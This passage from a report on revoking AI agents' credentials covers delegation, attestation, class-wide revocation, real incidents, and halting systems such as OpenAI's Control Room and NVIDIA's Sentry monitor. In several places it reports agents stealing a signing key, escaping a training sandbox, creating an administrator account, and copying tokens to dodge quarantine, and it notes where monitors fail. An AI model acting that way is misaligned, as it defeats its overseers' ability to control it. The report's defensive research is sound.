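 set different rules for different actions. It might accept a ten-minute-old status from an agent reading a page but require a live check before a payment. For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest either pausing new actions until the gateways have confirmed the revocation or checking each action with the issuer. They don't recommend a single policy for all cases, and probably no single policy would suit them all.

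### What happened with web certificates

The web has long dealt with this problem. Secure websites present a certificate to each visitor's browser. If a thief steals the private key behind a certificate, the issuing authority revokes it, and the revocation then has to reach browsers. Authorities first published lists of revoked certificates and later added OCSP, a live query service.

For years, most browsers that used OCSP failed open, meaning they loaded the page if no answer came. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared these checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who can impersonate a website can usually block the query as well. Chrome stopped making most of these queries that year and switched to a short list of revocations that Google pushed to it.

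In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Yabing Liu and colleagues measured how revocation worked on the web after Heartbleed, a software flaw that had exposed many private keys. They found that 8% of the certificates in use on websites had been revoked. Mobile browsers never checked for revocation, and the revocation list Google pushed to Chrome covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

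Compression later made complete lists practical. In 2017, researchers proposed CRLite, a system that packs all known revocations into a file small enough for a browser to store. Mozilla turned it on for desktop Firefox users in 2025, with downloads averaging about 300 kilobytes a day. The browser looks up each certificate in its own copy, so there is no query for an attacker to block, and the authority doesn't learn which sites people visit. That August, the large certificate authority Let's Encrypt shut down its live query service, mainly for privacy reasons. At its busiest, the service answered about 340 billion queries a month.

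Certificate authorities and browser makers have also agreed to shorten certificate lifetimes. Since March 2026, a new certificate can last at most 200 days, down from 398. The limit is due to fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days, short enough that it leaves out revocation information. Renewing certificates this often requires automation, which should also make it easier to replace them after a mass revocation like DigiCert's in 2024.

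For agents, this history is encouraging about cost and privacy but discouraging about speed. After three decades, routine revocation on the web still doesn't happen within minutes. CRLite sends updates in batches hours apart, and even a six-day certificate lasts far too long for an incident that unfolds in an afternoon.

Agent credentials have some advantages over web certificates. There are far fewer services than browsers, and a service can keep a permanent connection to an issuer. Service operators also have their own systems to protect. But the commercial pressure to fail open is much the same. A shop that turns away its customers' agents during an outage will lose sales, just as a browser that refused to load pages whenever a certificate authority's server was down would have lost users.

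### Sub-agents and shared agents

An agent may pass part of its authority to sub-agents, which may pass it on again, so delays in revocation can add up. Suppose an agent can use its 60-minute token at any time before it expires to obtain a new 60-minute token for a sub-agent, the sub-agent can do the same for a third agent, and nobody checks whether the original token is still valid. If both wait until just before their tokens expire, the third agent can still be working almost three hours after the revocation. The issuer can prevent this by ensuring that no token expires later than the one used to obtain it.

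Cache delays add up in the same way. If three agents in a chain each rely on a status up to five minutes old from the one above, a revocation at the top takes up to 15 minutes to reach the bottom, or 7½ on average. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* describes one design with this problem. The design can revoke any branch of a delegation tree, but it gets slower as the tree gets deeper.

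Heartbeats are another way to limit the delay before a revocation takes effect. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, a scheme in which a sub-agent's credential works only with recent proof that its parent is still live. Once the proofs stop, the credentials below the parent lapse. The limit depends on assumptions about timing and key security. For instance, someone who stole the parent's key might be able to keep producing proofs.

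*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every agent and tying it to a legally responsible person. Revoking one agent would invalidate every credential derived from it, so its sub-agents would lose their authority without separate instructions. The system would push the revocation to the checkpoints that hold derived credentials, including those of other organisations. An organisation that missed the message would stop relying on the credential when it expired, so the expiry date would set the maximum delay.

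This combination of pushing and expiry is sensible, but so far it is only a design, and the paper leaves the detailed protocols and testing to future work. The paper also allows contracts to specify a notice period, or time to fix a breach, before a revocation takes effect. In an emergency, revocation should come first, so contracts would need to set that period to zero for dangerous conduct.

Blycha and colleagues also note that delay can create legal liability. Revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but under common law a principal who has presented the agent as authorised may still have to honour its deals with people who act in good faith and don't know about the revocation. If the recommendation agent keeps buying things for half an hour after noon, its user may have to pay for them.

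Cutting off everything below a revoked agent can also cut off too much. An agent may take authority from several others, but revocation lists and status queries cancel a whole credential rather than one link between agents (*VERA*, 2026). Suppose that the recommendation agent and another company's bookkeeping agent both use the same price-lookup agent. If the recommendation agent is revoked, revoking the lookup agent's credential too would interrupt the bookkeeping. But if the lookup agent keeps its credential, it might finish the revoked agent's work under the other company's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this risk and proposes letting the shared agent continue only after a recorded switch to authority that doesn't depend on the revoked source.

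### Work already in the queue

Work that an agent started before its revocation may also continue afterward. In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent reserves something with an outside provider and leaves a message in a queue for a remote worker to act on. The agent's operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the program has stopped running. The remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

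In both the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, cancelling a task only asks for it to stop. A successful reply to that request doesn't prove that all the underlying work has stopped.

In Zhu and Wang's remedy, the issuer first stops granting new authority from the revoked source. Each provider then installs a "fence", which checks actions at the point where they would become final and refuses any that rely on the old authority. The providers also account for what they accepted before installing the fence and for any work they passed to one another. If any account is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however much time has passed.

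In the tests, neither cancellation alone nor cutting off new authority alone stopped a scheduled action. Adding the fence blocked the action, even after a restart. The tests involved no real outside providers, so they support the method's logic but not its practicality. The method needs cooperation from every provider that might hold unfinished work, and it can't undo anything that was final before the fence was in place.

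*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that services should check an agent's authority each time it uses a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the task. This simpler rule covers part of the problem. For queued work, the service has to check authority when it carries out an instruction, which may be hours after accepting it.

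### Proof that a revocation took effect

Before declaring an incident over, an issuer needs to know whether its revocation worked, and the usual status reports don't confirm that. Under Parecki's draft, a success reply means only that the revocation has begun. The issuer may send another message when the revocation is complete, but doesn't have to.

Liu and colleagues tested what can go wrong after a revocation message has arrived safely. They set up 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways guarding a file store and a database. Two receivers got revocation messages from Keycloak, a widely used open-source login system, and each forwarded them to four gateways. In every round, they ended a real login session and then tried 225 actions that should no longer have been possible.

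When everything worked, the gateways refused all of them. The researchers then blocked the connections from one receiver to its four gateways and left everything else running. The receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so from Keycloak's side the delivery had succeeded. But its gateways admitted all 112 actions they received, and every one took effect. After the researchers restored the connections, the gateways again refused everything. The results were identical in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines.

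The failure rate of 112 in 225, or about half, doesn't apply outside the experiment, because the researchers put half the gateways behind the broken link and didn't measure how often such faults occur in practice. The experiment is useful because it showed that the sender saw the same messages whether or not the revocation had worked. An issuer could therefore believe a revocation had succeeded and stop checking while half the gateways were still open.

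They also tested a live agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, that could react to what happened. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further attempts across 20 runs, and all failed. When the message reached the receiver but not the gateway, the agent made 344 further calls across 20 runs, and 145 changed a file or a database. The agent completed few of its assigned tasks, so a more capable one might have done more in the same time.

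To confirm a revocation, Liu and colleagues require a receipt from every gateway and separate evidence, over a set period, that none of the agent's actions took effect. They compared this test with simpler rules on eight cases, in seven of which the revocation was incomplete. A rule that accepted a stored message as proof got all seven wrong. A rule that accepted gateway receipts got five wrong, because a receipt doesn't show what happened afterwards. The full test made no errors, though the cases came from the team's own list of faults. Storing 1,024 receipts one at a time took almost four seconds, and the researchers say a system in real use would have to store them in batches or use a different database.

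The sender also needs a way to repair failures. Once a receiver acknowledges a pushed message, the sender no longer treats it as pending, so polling does not automatically serve as a backup for pushing. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways and a fifth of the messages suppressed, each gateway let through an average of about 0.9 forbidden calls when pushing was combined with an independent repair route, compared with 50.5 when gateways polled a log. When half the messages were suppressed, the repairs exceeded the simulation's traffic limit, while polling stayed within it.

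The gap between revoking an agent's access and refusing its requests is much smaller if a single system does both. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that planted fake credentials as bait and revoked the access of any agent that used one. It caught three agents and refused all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access. The gateway didn't have to notify any other system, so the result doesn't show how well revocation works across companies.

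Full confirmation also requires a list of every gateway that might admit the agent. An organisation can draw one up for its own systems, and a group of companies with shared rules could agree on one. Reid and colleagues distinguish both arrangements from open environments, where agents meet services that have no common governance. The issuer doesn't know everyone who accepts its credentials in an open environment, so it can't notify them all or collect their receipts. A service there that never checks for revocations itself will accept the credential until it expires.

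## Revoking all agents that share a model version, scaffold or supplier

An issuer that revokes agents one at a time will fall behind if the fault lies in something that many of them share. Suppose a developer releases a defective model update, and every agent built on that model starts to mishandle the same sort of request. Or suppose an attacker takes over a plugin that thousands of scaffolds load, and uses it to send instructions to all their agents. In either case the issuer needs to stop every agent that uses the faulty model or plugin, including those that haven't yet done anything wrong.

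A stolen signing key, like the one that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face, requires an even broader revocation. The thief can write any model version or owner into a forged credential, so services can't use those attributes to tell real agents from fake ones. Services have to refuse everything signed with that key.

Having many agents doesn't protect an organisation against a fault they share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that a bad update to a shared model affects every agent at once. If agents failed independently, an organisation with many of them could expect only a small share to fail at any one time. The paper also proves that some common risk can remain even when every agent runs a different model, if the agents' responsiveness varies with their environment. For instance, a poisoned web page might mislead agents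 that run different models, and their credentials wouldn't record which of them had read it.

Aviation and consumer safety have long had ways to act on a whole class of products. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to aircraft tail numbers, which link each plane to its maintenance history, and to the serial numbers that make product recalls possible. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes within five months. The grounding covered hundreds of aircraft that had never crashed but had the same flight-control software.

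Revoking agents differs from grounding aircraft or recalling products in three ways. An agent's operator may not notice when a supplier replaces the model overnight, whereas an airline knows which type of plane it flies. Services can refuse a revoked agent without its owner's help, but a recalled heater stays plugged in until its owner acts. Revocation can also take effect while an agent is halfway through a task, while a grounding order stops planes before takeoff.

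### Coverage and precision

Two numbers describe how well a class-wide revocation fits the fault. *Coverage* is the share of the faulty agents that it stops. *Precision* is the share of the stopped agents that are faulty. If *F* agents are faulty, the revocation stops *S* agents, and *B* agents belong to both groups, then

coverage = *B* / *F* and precision = *B* / *S*.

Take a hypothetical model version with 2 million agents, 1% of them faulty. Revoking the whole version stops all 20,000 faulty agents, along with 1,980,000 healthy ones. Now suppose that most of the faulty agents also use version 4.2 of a particular scaffold, and that most of those have a certain plugin switched on. Each added condition narrows the cut:

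| Condition | Agents stopped | Faulty agents stopped | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 100% | 1% |
| Model version and scaffold 4.2 | 50,000 | 19,000 | 95% | 38% |
| Model version, scaffold 4.2 and plugin | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% | 90% |

Adding the scaffold to the revocation criteria spares 1,949,000 healthy agents but leaves 1,000 faulty ones running. This is worthwhile unless leaving a faulty agent running does more than 1,949 times as much harm as stopping a healthy one. Adding the plugin spares another 29,000 healthy agents but misses another 1,000 faulty ones, so the break-even ratio for this step is only 29. Including the plugin is probably best for agents that post spam, but it's probably better to leave it out for agents that can empty bank accounts.

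These figures count an agent as faulty only if it is misbehaving. But a bad update may have put the same defect into all 2 million agents, and the other 99% may not yet have received the request that triggers it. Revoking the whole version would then have a precision of 100%, and the narrower revocations would leave more than 1.9 million defective agents running. Regulators treated the 737 MAX as this kind of case when they grounded it. So before narrowing a revocation, an investigator needs some idea of why the other agents are not misbehaving.

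### Choosing the condition from early reports

Early in an incident nobody knows the figures in the table, so an investigator has to estimate them. Suppose the issuer has 10 million active agents in all and has received credible reports about 40 of them (false alarms about single agents are a separate problem). The investigator looks up the attributes of the 40 and compares them with those of the whole population:

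| Attribute | Share of the 40 reported agents | Share of all 10 million agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in English | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |
| Model version | 100% | 20% | 5 |
| Model version and scaffold 4.2 | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| Model version, scaffold 4.2 and plugin | 90% | 0.2% | 450 |

Nine in ten of the reported agents work in English, but nearly the same share of the other agents do too, so language doesn't explain the reports. The combination of model and scaffold is 190 times as common among the reported agents as in the population. To see whether the scaffold alone causes the fault, the investigator checks agents that run it on other models. If 50,000 such agents exist and none has been reported, the fault probably requires both the model and the scaffold.

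The investigator can also use the reports to estimate coverage. If 38 of the 40 reported agents match a condition, revoking on that condition should catch about 95% of the faulty agents. The reports can't be used to estimate precision, the share of matching agents that are faulty, because nobody files reports about healthy agents. To estimate precision, the investigator can read the logs of a random sample of, say, 100 agents that match the condition. If 38 show the fault, precision is about 38%.

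These estimates are unreliable when the sample is small. With 38 matches in 40, the true coverage could plausibly be as low as 83%, and with 4 in 4 it could be as low as 40%. The investigator should also count agents rather than complaints, since one agent may generate hundreds of complaints, and should allow for some services reporting more readily than others. With only a handful of reports, a wide but mild quarantine is safer. The issuer could suspend payments and outgoing messages for the whole model version, then release each group of agents as its sample comes back clean.

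### What the credential has to record

An issuer can revoke agents by scaffold version only if somebody recorded that version before the incident. Several proposals list the attributes to record. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, covers an agent's type, model, version, provider, instance and chain of delegation. Surapani and colleagues would also register an agent's tools, memory stores, sources of retrieved information and right to create sub-agents.

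*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, adds a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to the agent's credential. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes completely if any part of the file does. The credential can also point to a list of the software the agent depends on, which would help when the compromised part is a library that the deployer never chose directly.

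No single party knows all of this at first hand. A sensible division would be:

| Attribute | Fault it helps to isolate | Who can best vouch for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Defective update | The company that runs the model | The name may stay the same when the model changes |
| Scaffold version and tools | Compromised scaffold or plugin | The deployer, ideally with hardware evidence | The agent may gain tools later |
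| Deployer | Bad configuration or stolen key | The issuer, after checking the company | One supplier may stand behind many deployers |
| Parent agent | Bad instructions passed to sub-agents | The parent, by signing the delegation | A user can start a sub-agent by hand |

If the issuer signs one statement covering everything, a service can't tell which parts the issuer checked and which it copied from a form. Messous and colleagues allow for nested statements, each signed by the owner of the component it describes. For a model whose weights are secret because the agent reaches it through a company's cloud service, they suggest naming the model and having the verifier match the name against the provider's own endorsement.

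The issuer can then use either of two methods to revoke every agent that meets a condition. It can search its database for matching agents and revoke their credentials individually, which keeps the attributes private. Or it can publish the condition and let each service check agents against it. The second method works across many issuers, but services must be able to read the attributes, and all issuers must use the same names for the same model and scaffold versions.

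### Evidence from the hardware

A credential can remain valid after the agent behind it changes. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the container but not its content, meaning the model's weights and system prompt (its standing instructions). *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise warns that an agent with correctly issued credentials may be running a compromised model on a machine somebody has tampered with.

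Hardware attestation addresses this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. As the software loads, a protected part of the machine computes a hash of each component.
2. The party that wants proof sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the number with a key that nobody can extract from the device.
4. The checking party verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of known versions.

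*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system that measures components in layers: the model, any fine-tuning adapters (small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour), the agent's code and the program that coordinates it. Layering saves time because Omega measures only what is new. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such systems, Omega also includes the measured identity in messages between agents, so they can check each other before working together.

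Storing a separate hash for each component of an agent's configuration in its credential would also help with class-wide revocation. An issuer could then revoke every agent with a faulty scaffold by specifying that scaffold's hash, even if the agents' system prompts differed. With only one hash of the entire configuration, those different prompts would give the agents unrelated hashes, and an issuer could not use them to identify the shared scaffold.

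Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested what a check of this kind adds. They simulated a federation of organisations and ran each of 14 attacks up to 75 times at each stage, with five different models as the agents. When an attacker quietly swapped an agent's model for an older one, defences based on identity and certificates never caught it, because the key and certificate hadn't changed and the substitute still did its job. A check of the running model against the approved one caught the swap every time. With checks of this kind, the defences also stopped 100% of altered system prompts, up from 27%, and 100% of poisoned tools, up from 81%.

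Those perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulation ran as one program that compared the current model, tools and prompt with stored values and could hardly miss a mismatch. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for real use, the machine running the agent reports its own configuration, so a compromised machine could send a false report that the software could not detect. Hardware attestation is meant to detect such reports.

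*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) found that most services offering language models over the internet lack the hardware needed for attestation. As a substitute, it proposes rerunning the declared model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, though this gives only probable confirmation. It also cautions that an agent on attested hardware can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. For the near future, then, most class-wide revocations will have to rely on what deployers and model providers declare.

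### Where the attributes mislead

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, so a rule that names the faulty model's hash will miss every fine-tuned version. Chan and colleagues propose giving fine-tuned systems new identifiers that link back to the original, which would let an issuer follow the links and revoke the descendants too. Fine-tuning may or may not have removed the fault, so revoking all the descendants would catch more faulty agents but might also catch an unknown number of sound ones. Testing a sample of the descendants is the only good way to estimate that number. When people download a model and fine-tune it on their own machines, there may be no link to follow. Adapters are easier to handle because they leave the original weights, and therefore their hash, unchanged.

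Many agents use several models, perhaps one to plan and another to read images. Messous and colleagues give each model its own entry in the credential, so an issuer could revoke every agent that uses a faulty model at all. That may be excessive if an agent uses the model for only one request in a hundred. A less strict rule would let the deployer remove the faulty model and apply for a new credential. But the entries may be incomplete. Chan and colleagues note that a user can combine agents hosted by two companies into one system without either company detecting it.

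Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Chan and colleagues say that a new underlying model should mean a new system identifier, but records are often out of date. When they wrote in 2024, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card since the first. Surapani and colleagues treat a change of model or prompt as a reason to revoke the old credential, and would require new approval when an agent gains a tool. One framework that Otsuka and colleagues describe includes a hash of the model in the agent's identity, so any change to the model automatically invalidates that identity.

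A dishonest supplier may also bill customers for one model and run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard to detect because outsiders see only the answers, and the supplier can mix genuine answers with substitutes or behave well when it recognises a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies low rates of substitution as the hard case. If a supplier substitutes 2% of answers, an auditor who sends 100 requests has to spot, on average, two substitutes among 98 genuine answers. The paper's proposed audit may flag an honest supplier up to 10% of the time, which is acceptable for deciding whom to investigate but much too high for revoking agents automatically.

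Some agents may eventually rewrite their own code. Such an agent could replace itself, split into several copies or roll back to an earlier version, possibly a faulty one. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* proposes giving each generation its own identity and preventing a rolled-back agent from reusing old authority, so that an issuer could revoke an agent and all its descendants.

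Revoking a class of parent agents raises a different problem, because a sub-agent may have several parents. *VERA* holds that a sub-agent should keep working as long as one valid source of authority remains. The price-lookup agent in the earlier example serves both a recommendation agent and a bookkeeping agent, so it would keep running if only one of them were revoked. If both use the faulty scaffold and lose their credentials together, it has no valid parent left and must stop. An issuer that works out the effect of each revocation separately and adds up the results will miss that the price-lookup agent must stop.

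The most obvious difficulty is that operators can lie about which version their agents use. An operator who hears that services are refusing scaffold 4.2 has a reason to claim version 4.3. Operators had less reason to lie before the incident, because nobody knew which version would turn out to be faulty. Issuers should therefore rely on attributes recorded before the incident, and ask for stronger evidence from anyone who applies for a new credential just after a revocation. This works reasonably well for accidents but does little against an attacker who has lied from the start. In that case, revoking the class will stop the agents whose operators reported truthfully and miss the attacker's.

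### Salesloft Drift and Facebook's certificate

Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Each company stored customer data in a Salesforce account and gave Drift tokens for that account so it could record sales leads. Between March and June 2025, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

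In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found for Google that the intruders used the tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

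Twelve days passed between the first misuse and the revocation. Salesloft said in a notice of 20 August, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), that it had detected the problem that day. If so, detection took up almost all of the delay, and faster revocation would have saved hours at most. The revocation was comparatively simple because all the tokens gave access to one platform, which could cancel them without waiting for 700 customers to act.

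Precision was probably high, since any customer's token might have been among those stolen. Coverage was incomplete because the first condition for revocation was "Drift and Salesforce" when it should have been "Drift". Salesloft at first believed that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

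The intruders had also searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, and revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel these. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that the data taken from the internet company Cloudflare included 104 such tokens, and that nobody notified Cloudflare until 23 August. Salesloft's notice had asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not indicate that the old tokens had been stolen. Customers needed that information to replace their other keys.

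Apple's revocation of a Facebook certificate in January 2019 had low precision. Apple lets large companies sign iPhone apps for their own employees with an enterprise certificate, and the apps run only while it is valid. Facebook had paid people to install an app that collected data about them, and had used its enterprise certificate to bypass the App Store. MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019) reports that Apple revoked the certificate for this breach of its rules, which also disabled the apps Facebook's employees used.

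Facebook's research app had broken Apple's rules, but every internal app signed with the same certificate stopped working. On 30 January, employees couldn't open test versions of Facebook's products, look up transport or order lunch, according to TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook's Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019). The research app remained available on Android phones, which Apple didn't control. Apple restored the certificate within about two days.

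Apple was punishing a breach of contract, so it may not have minded the disruption. But it could not have stopped only the offending app by revoking the certificate, because Facebook used the same certificate for all its internal apps. A company that runs many agents can avoid this by giving each product its own credential.

### Microsoft's agent blueprints

Microsoft's Entra, which many organisations use to manage logins, lets an administrator revoke a whole class of agents at once. The administrator creates each agent identity from a template called a blueprint, which holds a description, the publisher's name, shared permissions and, most importantly, the credentials. An agent identity has no password or key of its own. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that the software first uses the blueprint's credential to get a token that names the agent, then exchanges it for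 a second token that the agent can work with. If an administrator disables the blueprint, the exchange fails for every agent made from it.

Microsoft gives the example of a company with separate sales assistants for North America, South America, startups and other markets. All come from one "Sales Assistant" blueprint, so an administrator can disable them together. The administrator can also disable a single agent, or use a policy to block every agent identity in the organisation. Disabling a blueprint leaves its agents' identities in place and is meant for temporary stops. Deleting the blueprint also removes those identities, but Microsoft warns that the removal may take hours or days. Customers have 30 days to restore what they deleted.

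*Surfing the AI Wave* (Simons, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, says that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". The documentation makes a weaker claim, that the agents can no longer authenticate. As with other revocations, tokens already issued may still work for a while, and the program itself may keep running.

Coverage also has gaps. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* notes that agents made with earlier versions of the company's tools may have ordinary application identities, which belong to no blueprint. It also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents under generic ones, making them harder to find in a later incident. The shared properties that Microsoft lists for a blueprint don't include the model version. If one faulty model runs under ten blueprints, an administrator would have to work out which ten, and disabling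 them might also stop agents that run on other models.

Blueprints also let an attacker take over a whole class of agents. One blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each organisation that uses it, and anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as all of them, across every organisation. Customers can't see the credentials of a blueprint that another company publishes, so in a later post in the series, Datadog Security Labs advises them to create a local version where they can and control its credentials themselves. This protects them if somebody breaks into the publisher, but the agents then no longer share a blueprint across organisations, and each customer has to disable its own copy.

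## What revocation cannot reach, compared with shutting down compute or networks

Any revocation, like disabling a Microsoft blueprint, stops an agent's access but leaves its computation running. It also works only where services refuse or restrict agents without a valid credential.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates an AI system's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities around the system that it could use to affect the world, such as a command line or an internet connection. Permissions are the authorisations that people give it to use them. Revoking an agent's credential removes permissions, but the agent keeps its command line, its connection, its memory and any data it has copied., Removing those requires someone to act on the machine,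 the model or the network.

### Four places to stop an agent

The table compares the places where somebody can step in. The speeds are rough and don't include the time it takes to detect the problem and decide to act.

| | Hardware or cloud account | Model provider's interface | Credential at relying services | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The machine's owner or the cloud company | The company that runs the model | The issuer, together with each service that checks | Internet and hosting companies, or a government |
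| How fast | Milliseconds with a monitor in place, hours if someone must first find the machine | Seconds with a system built for it, otherwise hours | Minutes, or longer where a service misses the message | Minutes for one address, far longer for a region |
| What stops | Everything the agent runs there | The agent's planning | Access to services that check | Traffic on the blocked routes |
| What survives | Copies elsewhere, and jobs already sent to other companies | Programs the agent has already started, and agents that can switch models | The agent itself, and its access everywhere else | The agent itself, and anything it can do locally or by another route |
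| Reversible? | Yes, if someone saves the memory first | Yes | Yes, if the issuer suspends the credential | The block is, but damage from the outage may not be |
| Who else suffers | Anyone whose work shares the machine or account | Other users, if the provider blocks a whole account or model | Agents that share the credential, and the people relying on them | Everyone on the same routes |

Revoking an agent's identity requires only its identifier, which the agent has shown to every service that checked it, whereas switching off its machine requires knowing where it is running. This matters when a victim can't trace an attack. Hugging Face locked out its intruders on 13 July but didn't learn whose machines they were running on for another week, so it could not have had those machines switched off in the meantime.

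Most agents need a new reply from the model to decide each step, so a model provider can stop them by cutting off replies. But the scaffold may finish the step it is on, and some scaffolds can switch to another company's model. A program the agent wrote and launched earlier may not need a model.

Blocking a network can also interfere with revocation. If a government cuts a region's connections, revocation messages no longer reach the services there, and those that fail open will keep admitting revoked agents from inside the region. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem.

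### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it could halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this. It tracks the jobs in which OpenAI's models generate output for research, including the agents it runs in training and testing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

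1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

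This is a form of revocation. Control Room works like a live status query with a very short cache, and it fails closed. It is stronger than revocation at websites because an agent can work without any one website but not without its model. OpenAI also controls every checkpoint, so it doesn't have to work out who might still accept a revoked job. Failing closed is also practical for OpenAI because an outage delays only its own research, not customers' orders and payments.

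A system that requires authorization for every job before each output might have helped OpenAI in July, when it took days to find every running copy of one model, because nobody would have needed to hunt for the copies. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI needed 2½ hours to stop another agent, which had reached the internet from a training sandbox.

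However, the 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures under which alerting staff and ruling out a false alarm can take up to an hour. At the earlier hypothetical rate of 2 actions a minute, 1,200 agents would take 144,000 actions in that hour and another 1,400 in the 35 seconds. An instant halt would therefore prevent only about 1% of the total. Automatic pauses prevent far more because they remove the wait for a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet.

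The 35-second figure applies to research jobs. Models that serve customers run on a different, more centralised system, which 凤凰网 reports has its own emergency shutdown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, likewise treats research, internal use and public release separately. So the figure doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could stop a customer's agent. Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as creating an administrator account for itself.

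### NVIDIA's hardware monitor

In September 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which stops agents at the machine they run on. The agent runs in a software sandbox on the main processor. A separate chip, which carries the machine's only connection to the model, watches the agent and can cut it off. NVIDIA compares the design to a web browser, which confines each page to its own sandbox instead of trusting web developers to behave.

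A technical post by NVIDIA (2026) describes the monitor, called Sentry. One component decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another reads the machine's memory from outside to check whether the agent's software has changed. AI classifiers look for behaviour that departs from the agent's intended task. Sentry doesn't rely on the agent to report its own conduct, and it is meant to keep working even if the agent takes over the main processor. It also keeps tamper-evident records on the separate chip, which investigators would need after a quarantine.

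NVIDIA claims that its own product, Sentry, can contain an agent within milliseconds, but this figure covers only containment. A rule or a classifier has to flag the agent first, so an agent that does harm while following every rule could continue indefinitely. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* that more than 100 industry partners are involved. However, the design depends on particular NVIDIA chips, which somebody running an agent on a home computer won't have.

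Sentry and revocable credentials could compensate for each other's weaknesses. A quarantined agent may already have copied its access tokens to another machine, where Sentry can't detect them, but services can still refuse those tokens. An agent whose credentials have been revoked keeps running unless someone stops the machine. The issuer could send its revocation message to Sentry as well as to the services, so that the agent lost its access and its ability to run at about the same time. The issuer and the operator would have to agree on this beforehand, and the operator would have to accept outside orders to stop its own machines.

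### Five cases

Credentials work best when a company hosts the agent and the fault is ordinary, as with the malfunctioning recommendation agent. The issuer suspends the credential, and services that check it reject the agent, even if the deployer is slow to answer complaints. The deployer then pauses the agent and saves its state, without anyone shutting down a data centre or a network.

If an attacker hijacks the same agent through a prompt injection, its credential is still genuine and may even help the attacker, because services will trust the agent more than they would a stranger. Once someone notices the hijacking, revocation works well because the attacker relies on the agent's access. But the injected text may still be on the web page where the agent found it, and it could hijack the next instance that reads it. The attacker may also have used the agent to collect passwords, as the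 Drift intruders did, and revoking the agent doesn't cancel those. Suspension suits this case better than permanent removal because the principal is a victim too.

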